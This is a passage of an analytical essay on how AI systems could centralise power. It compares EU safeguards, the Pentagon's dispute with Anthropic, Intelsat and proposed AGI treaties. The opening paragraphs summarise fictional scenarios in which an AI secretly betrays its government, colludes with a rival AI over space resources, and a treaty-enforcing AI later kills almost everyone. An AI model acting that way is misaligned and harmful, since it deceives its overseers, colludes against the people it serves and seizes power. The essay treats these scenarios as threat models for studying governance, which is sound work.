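Each stage is voluntary and popular, and the treaty deliberately makes leaving difficult, because a promise that either side could easily break would not end the arms race. Moravcsik gives the same explanation for why governments create bodies they can't control. But the Chinese government doesn't know what it is agreeing to. Its AI has secretly betrayed it and made a bargain with the American AI over the resources of outer space, and Consensus-1 will enforce that bargain as well as the treaty.

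In the scenario's other ending, neither AI serves its government. The governments hold the same public ceremony for the treaty, but Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the AIs that designed it. It runs the world peacefully for a few months and then kills almost everyone. The governments take nearly the same steps in both endings, but the outcome depends on whether the American AI is trustworthy, which the people who sign the treaty cannot check for themselves.

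Even in the better ending, it is unclear who rules. OpenBrain's AI answers to an Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, so a company and a state can hold power together. According to the scenario's appendix, the public would eventually realise how powerful the committee was and demand control, and the committee would then have to give way or end democracy. A member who objected to a power grab could alert Congress, and as long as the committee was split, the AIs would not serve only one side.

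In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), competition between companies leads to the central authority it was supposed to prevent. This version changes the story so that three American companies start out only a month apart. Two of them merge, and the president makes the third sell most of its computing power to the new company. A rogue AI then offers its services to dozens of countries, and some accept because they fear being left behind, the kind of pressure Gruber described. The crisis ends with another treaty, and Consensus-1 again runs on most of the world's AI chips.

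These are invented stories, so they show that a voluntary route to a single AI authority is conceivable but give no evidence of how likely it is. Kokotajlo himself found the events of the second one "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". In both, the pressure comes from fear of war rather than from links between everyday tasks. That makes the European Defence Community a better comparison than coal and steel, though no parliament stops the treaty in the stories.

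### How concentrated are the suppliers?

No company is known to have a lead like the one MacAskill and Hadshar describe. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project saw a few companies competing for first place in the United States. Customers can also use downloadable models, as Airbnb and DoorDash do with Chinese ones. These models limit a vendor's power less the further they trail the best closed models, which only their developers can run.

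That would hardly matter for most coordinating roles. A hospital that disliked its vendor's terms could switch to a downloadable model about as good as the best one on sale three months earlier, which would be good enough to schedule staff shifts. The vendor would therefore have limited power to dictate terms, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their models and the hospital can get the computers to run them.

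The same three-month gap would be less reassuring about the risk of one company suddenly pulling ahead. Customers can compare only the models on sale, and a company might keep a much better one to itself. Three months could also become a large gap if progress sped up. And being able to download a model doesn't give people the computing power needed to run millions of copies.

Concentration could also come from customers who all choose the same model. Suppose each of the five hospitals uses a different model, and each model has an independent 10% chance of giving bad advice about a new drug. The chance that all five hospitals get bad advice is one in 100,000. If they all use the same model and ask the same question, it could be as high as 10%. That is a good reason to use different models, but making the same mistake doesn't mean the hospitals are under common control, just as doctors who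 trained from the same textbook may make the same errors without taking orders from its author.

The model's users form a centre only if someone can direct the copies together. A vendor that runs the model on its own computers can change the model's behaviour for every customer overnight, so it has at least the means to govern them. A company that publishes a model for download gives up most of that control. The copies might also coordinate among themselves, as in *AI 2027*, where 400,000 copies of one AI share a memory and act almost as a single mind. The system would then be the centre, no matter who owned the computers.

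### The Pentagon and its supplier

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance has tested whether a state or a company sets the limits on a model's use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events based on the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on 26 February. He formalized Anthropic's supply-chain designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

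The government also tried to use its power over other companies. According to the court order reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the president announced a ban on Anthropic across all federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that military contractors must cut all commercial ties with the company. The judge pointed out that this would exclude even a contractor that used Claude only in a customer-service chatbot.

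Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported in May that government officials were nonetheless looking for a way to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats. In court, the government's lawyers argued that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" because of its views.

Courts have disagreed about how far the government could go. A federal judge in California found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and blocked the blacklist in August (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But Hegseth had also used a second law, and challenges under that law go to an appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the government two to one in September (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In October,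 Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse thinks it probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Both sides appeal to accountability. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, argues that officials who answer to the American people should set the terms of war, and that a supplier should not have "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

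AFPI is right that voters cannot dismiss Anthropic's board. But voters can hold officials to account only if courts and Congress are willing to check those officials, and courts are cautious in wartime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Washington court had earlier declined to interfere, citing "an active military conflict". Neither side's argument offers much to people in other countries, who depend on the same models but cannot vote out the company's board or the American government.

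So far, neither side has gained control over the other. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic change its terms, but it could end the relationship and replace Anthropic because several other companies could do the work. If only one company had had a suitable model, the government would have had to accept the company's limits, do without the model or take control of the company. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a government to take control once a company becomes powerful enough.

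## Which safeguards held in Europe, and would they work for AI?

A hospital or city that wants to be able to replace a supplier, as the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, has to arrange this before it depends on a system. European governments also tried to protect themselves in advance, and some of their safeguards worked much better than others.

### A list of powers

The EU may act only where the treaties give it the power, a principle lawyers call conferral. This principle is meant to stop the EU from deciding its own powers. It has kept most of education, health care and taxation national, but it is weaker where the treaties describe a goal instead of a task. For example, the EU may pass laws to make the single market work, and almost anything people buy and sell affects the market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because it went beyond this power. The EU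 then passed a narrower ban, which the Court upheld in 2006.

The treaties also contain two loosely worded reserve powers. Article 122 is the emergency clause used for the defence loans, and Article 352 lets governments act unanimously where the treaties grant no specific power. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) calls for stricter control of both.

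The AI counterpart is a contract that names specific tasks, such as "place orders of up to €10,000 with approved suppliers". If the contract instead sets a goal, such as "keep the wards supplied", a system could reasonably treat a dispute with a supplier as part of its job. Software can also enforce a limit more strictly than a treaty can. Withholding the login for the disputes database keeps the system out without a court having to decide whether disputes fall within its mandate.

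### The yellow card

Under the subsidiarity rule, the EU should use a power it shares with its members only if they can't achieve the aim well enough separately and the EU can do it better. The rule is meant to prevent centralisation for its own sake. The European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism* describes how national parliaments have helped to enforce it since 2009. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes and eight weeks to object to a proposed law. If the objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter in police and justice matters, they trigger a "yellow card" and the Commission must review its proposal. It can still keep the proposal unchanged if it gives reasons.

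Parliaments have managed this three times. The vote counts for the first two come from the Jacques Delors Centre (2016):

| Year | Proposal | Objections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on strikes and other collective action | 12 parliaments, 19 votes | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European Public Prosecutor's Office | 14 parliaments, 18 votes | The Commission kept it, and 20 states later went ahead without the rest |
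| 2016 | New rules for workers posted abroad | 14 chambers in 11 countries | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

Even the first case was only a partial success. The Commission denied that it had broken the subsidiarity rule and withdrew the proposal because too few governments and members of the European Parliament supported it. An "orange card" gives national ministers and the European Parliament a special chance to stop a proposed ordinary law if national parliaments holding more than half the votes object, but it has never been used. The Court of Justice has heard two subsidiarity cases that arose from the procedure and found no breach in either.

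The Commission may avoid some proposals because it expects objections, and a count of yellow cards would not include those cases. But the European Parliament found little evidence that the Commission changes its proposals much once objections arrive.

Committees from the national parliaments want to lower the usual threshold for starting the procedure from a third of the votes to a quarter. If each parliament independently had a 20% chance of objecting, about 7% of proposals would reach the one-third threshold and about 29% would reach the one-quarter threshold. The Commission opposes the change and argues that it would need a new treaty, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. But a lower threshold would only lead to more reviews by the institution that wrote the proposal.

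A better version of this safeguard would let two of the five hospitals block an extension of the system, rather than only ask the vendor to reconsider. Whoever proposed the extension would also have to compare it with what each hospital could do alone. That comparison might have identified the option of keeping spare stock, which was missing from the system's list.

### Unanimity and expiry dates

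One of the strongest safeguards has been the rule that the treaties can give the EU a new power only if all member states agree, so a majority can't hand over a minority's powers. The rule kept many policy areas national, though it did not stop the Court from deepening powers that governments had already granted. Moravcsik adds that the EU could grow only where agreement was unusually broad and reluctant governments received large payments elsewhere in the deal.

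An AI system's customers could similarly require fresh approval before it enters a new domain, and refuse to treat a software update as approval. They would still have to watch for equivalents of those payments, such as a discount on the rota service for any hospital that also uses the ordering service. The approval should come from a board that compares the whole arrangement with the situation before the first step, which was nobody's job during the hospitals' four successive decisions.

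Unanimity also has the drawback that Pierson described, since it protects powers the centre already has. An expiry date reverses this, because the power ends unless the participants renew it. Suppose the five hospitals vote on whether the system should go on settling their disputes, and each decides independently. The chance that it keeps the role depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Each hospital is 90% likely to want it | Each hospital is 40% likely to want it |
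|---|---|---|
| Continues unless all five vote to end it | Almost 100% | 92% |
| Ends unless a majority renews it | 99% | 32% |
| Ends unless all five renew it | 59% | 1% |

Renewal by majority looks best here. It keeps a popular arrangement almost as reliably as a permanent contract does, and usually ends an unpopular one. Requiring unanimity for renewal would often end an arrangement that nearly everyone liked.

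Europe's experience with expiry dates is mixed. The sanctions that froze the Russian central bank's assets needed unanimous renewal every six months, until governments voted by majority under Article 122 to replace that rule. The coal and steel treaty expired in 2002 after its 50-year term, but the European Community took over its remaining work and money because later treaties already covered the same industries. An expiry date for an AI system should therefore come while the customer still has people who can do the system's work, and nobody should be able to remove it by an easier vote than the one that set it.

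### Separate money and separate judges

Member states kept most taxation, spending and enforcement for themselves, which makes it hard for EU institutions to act against them. Moravcsik notes that governments have enough money of their own to offset the EU's priorities in farm and regional policy, where it spends most. This safeguard largely held, though joint borrowing has weakened it, and it protected Greece much less once Greece needed loans.

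A hospital could keep similar control by buying separate functions from separate suppliers. One system would propose an order and another, under the hospital's control, would release the payment. The hospital should check that the two suppliers don't use the same underlying model, since both systems might then miss the same mistake. A finance clerk who pays every bill the first system approves adds hardly any control.

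National courts checked the EU from outside its institutions. In 1974 Germany's Constitutional Court said it would test Community law against German basic rights as long as the Community lacked comparable protection. The Court of Justice expanded its case law on rights, and in 1986 the German court stopped its routine testing. The German court's 2020 ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases led to a fuller explanation of the policy but did not change it.

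But outside review can also protect a government from accountability. In 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the ruling party had filled with its own appointees, held that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution. This helped the government resist European rulings on the independence of Polish judges. A reviewer of AI decisions should therefore be independent of both the vendor and the customer. It would also need to see the evidence the system used, the system's draft and any changes a human made. The Quebec court had no such record and had to infer what had happened from invented citations alone.

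### Staying out and getting out

Opt-outs let a country refuse a step without stopping other countries from taking it. Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it a year later, after the other governments had agreed that Denmark could stay out of the euro, common defence and some other policies. Danes voted to give up the defence opt-out in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but they still use the krone. The euro opt-out has preserved Denmark's formal right to set interest rates but much less of its real authority over them, because Denmark ties the krone to the euro. Its central bank usually has to follow the European Central Bank, where it has no vote on interest rates.

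Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union protects a country that wants to leave the EU altogether. The country notifies the others, and its membership ends two years later even if they have agreed on nothing. Extending the deadline requires every country's consent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that the country can change its mind before it leaves. The clause held in that no one could stop Britain from leaving. It could not remove the economic cost, and the deadline put more pressure on Britain than on the other 27 countries. It also doesn't help a country like Greece that might want to leave only the euro.

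The AI equivalent of an opt-out is a contract that lets a hospital share its rota without sharing its ordering. A good exit clause would improve on Article 50 by requiring the vendor to continue the service on the old terms until a replacement works, perhaps for up to a year.

The hospital would also need records it could take to a new supplier. Besides past orders, they would have to include which rules the old system applied, which exceptions the hospitals allowed and why that system settled earlier disputes as it did, all in a format that other software can read. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect recorded knowledge to move control to headquarters, but a local manager who keeps a copy can use the same records to leave the old system.

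Some staff must still be able to do the work themselves. The hospital could run the rota by hand for one week every three months. That would give up about 8% of the time the system saves in a year, and it would show whether the hospital could manage without the system.

### A city extends its purchasing system

Suppose a city uses an AI system to compare bids and order road materials. Each year, suppliers contest about 300 penalties for late or faulty deliveries, and the city's lawyers take four months to settle each one. The AI system's vendor offers to let the same system decide each dispute within a day.

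Here the system would be judging its own work. If it ordered the wrong gravel, it would also decide whether the supplier was to blame. The city could still get much of the benefit by taking the decision in stages:

1. **Check the mandate.** The contract covers bids and orders, so the vendor can't switch on dispute resolution without a new agreement.
2. **Try the smaller step.** The city finds that many disputes drag on because the two sides have different delivery records. It gives both sides the same record, and some of the disputes disappear.
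3. **Ask for approval.** For the rest, the city council hears from suppliers as well as the purchasing department, then votes.
4. **Separate the functions.** A different company's system drafts the rulings, and an adjudicator from outside the purchasing department decides. Suppliers can choose the old procedure or appeal to a court.
5. **Limit the role.** The system handles only penalties below €5,000 and can't ban a supplier from future contracts. The city can refund a penalty, but a banned firm may go bankrupt before anyone corrects the mistake.
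6. **Keep the skill.** City lawyers decide one case in ten without seeing the draft, then compare the results.
7. **Set an end date.** The arrangement ends after 18 months unless the council renews it.

If all 300 cases remained, the lawyers would decide 30 a year. If they disagreed with the system in six of those, the estimated disagreement rate would be 20%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The council would learn more from reading the six cases than from the percentage.

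The safeguards would also cost money. Suppose the city's lawyers handle disputes for €200,000 a year, and the original vendor would do it for €40,000, saving €160,000. Using a separate supplier and an adjudicator instead would cost €90,000, and leaving some cases to the lawyers would cost another €20,000. The city would then save only €90,000, so separating the two roles and keeping its lawyers' skills current would cost it €70,000 a year. That may be too much for disputes about gravel. In more serious matters, close monitoring can make an AI system more expensive than a person, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, and the city should then leave the work with its lawyers.

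### Intelsat and the temporary bargain

Plans for a far more powerful centre also include expiry dates. In their Forethought note on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar argue that an international project to build AGI should begin under temporary terms, because people will be better able to design permanent ones after more thought and with help from AGI. Their model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

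Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history. In 1964 the United States led in satellite technology and wanted a quick agreement with its allies. They accepted interim terms that favoured it, in return for its promise to negotiate permanent ones later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over some allies.

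The promised talks on new agreements for Intelsat began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

This is good evidence that a dominant member can accept a temporary advantage and then give it up, although the circumstances helped. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, and the United States mainly wanted control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. The interim terms, which favoured the United States, also stayed in force until the new agreements replaced them, so delay did not hurt it.

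Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that adapts the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced AI models outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions. Major decisions would also need the support of six of the nine founders, so any four founders other than the United States could block them. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

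Five years between signing and talks could be far too long. If AGI improved as fast as MacAskill and Hadshar think possible, the country that controlled it might be much stronger when the talks began than when it signed. The opposite happened with satellites. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance grows.

The draft treaty therefore adds physical safeguards. Every founder's leader would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If it proves technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model and divide it among the founders, so that six of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. These safeguards would probably matter more than the date, since they would give the other founders something to bargain with. But they would have to work against a government with half the data centres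 on its own territory and AGI to help it.

### What if rivals skip the safeguards?

Vetoes can block good steps as well as bad ones. EU governments protected each other from penalties for weakening their own courts, and they took decades to agree on transport. Moravcsik notes that veto rules favour any group that can capture a few governments. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could cause an international AGI project to fall behind competitors or make mistakes that let AI take over.

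Competition makes the problem worse, because safeguards that a whole industry could afford may ruin the first firm to adopt them. Suppose a company charges €100 for a job that costs it €95, and proper checks would raise its costs by 10%, to €104.50. If it adopts the checks alone, it must either lose money on every job or raise its price and lose customers. If all its rivals must adopt them too, they can all charge more.

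Britain wants governments to deal with this together. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
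- Developers report risks and incidents openly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail may be beyond current technology. Britain's AI Security Institute warned that today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Compact is also only a proposal, and the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

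If governments did adopt it, the second and third guardrails would help people get reasons, which is part of accountability. But the principle that humans must stay in control doesn't specify which humans, so a vendor's board could satisfy it while the hospitals had no say. The four guardrails also don't limit how many tasks one system may take on or make that system easier to leave.

### Different rules that do the same job

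A global authority could impose safeguards on everyone, but it would be a new centre of power. Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that governments can cooperate without such an authority. The essay draws on a study of 1,041 policy documents produced by nine international bodies over a decade. Turbov expected them to split along geopolitical lines but found that they shared many aims, including data protection and accountability for algorithms, and differed mainly in method.

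Transparency is one example. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, relies on officials to authorise the use of AI and keep the final decision. ASEAN, the association of south-east Asian states, wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls such rules functionally equivalent because they achieve the same result by different means, and thinks countries should therefore accept each other's rules. If one forum became deadlocked, the others could carry on. Turbov also expects this kind of agreement to outlast a negotiated treaty, because it comes from problems every country has.

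The rules may be less equivalent than Turbov suggests. Someone may be notified that an AI system rejected their loan application but have no way to get the decision reversed. Policy documents also record what governments intend, and governments can agree on aims that none of them enforces.

Europe has tried a similar approach with goods since the *Cassis de Dijon* ruling, which required states to accept most of each other's product standards. Liqueur, for example, did not need a single European standard. But states disagreed about when they could refuse a product, and the Court of Justice had to decide, so keeping separate rules still gave a central institution more work.

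It might be enough for each of the five hospitals to keep its own scheduling system and accept another hospital's request for a surgeon if that hospital's system met a short list of requirements, such as giving a written reason for every change and allowing an appeal to a human within a day. If two hospitals disagreed about whether a system met the requirements, they could ask an outside inspector whose contract covered only that question and ended after a year.
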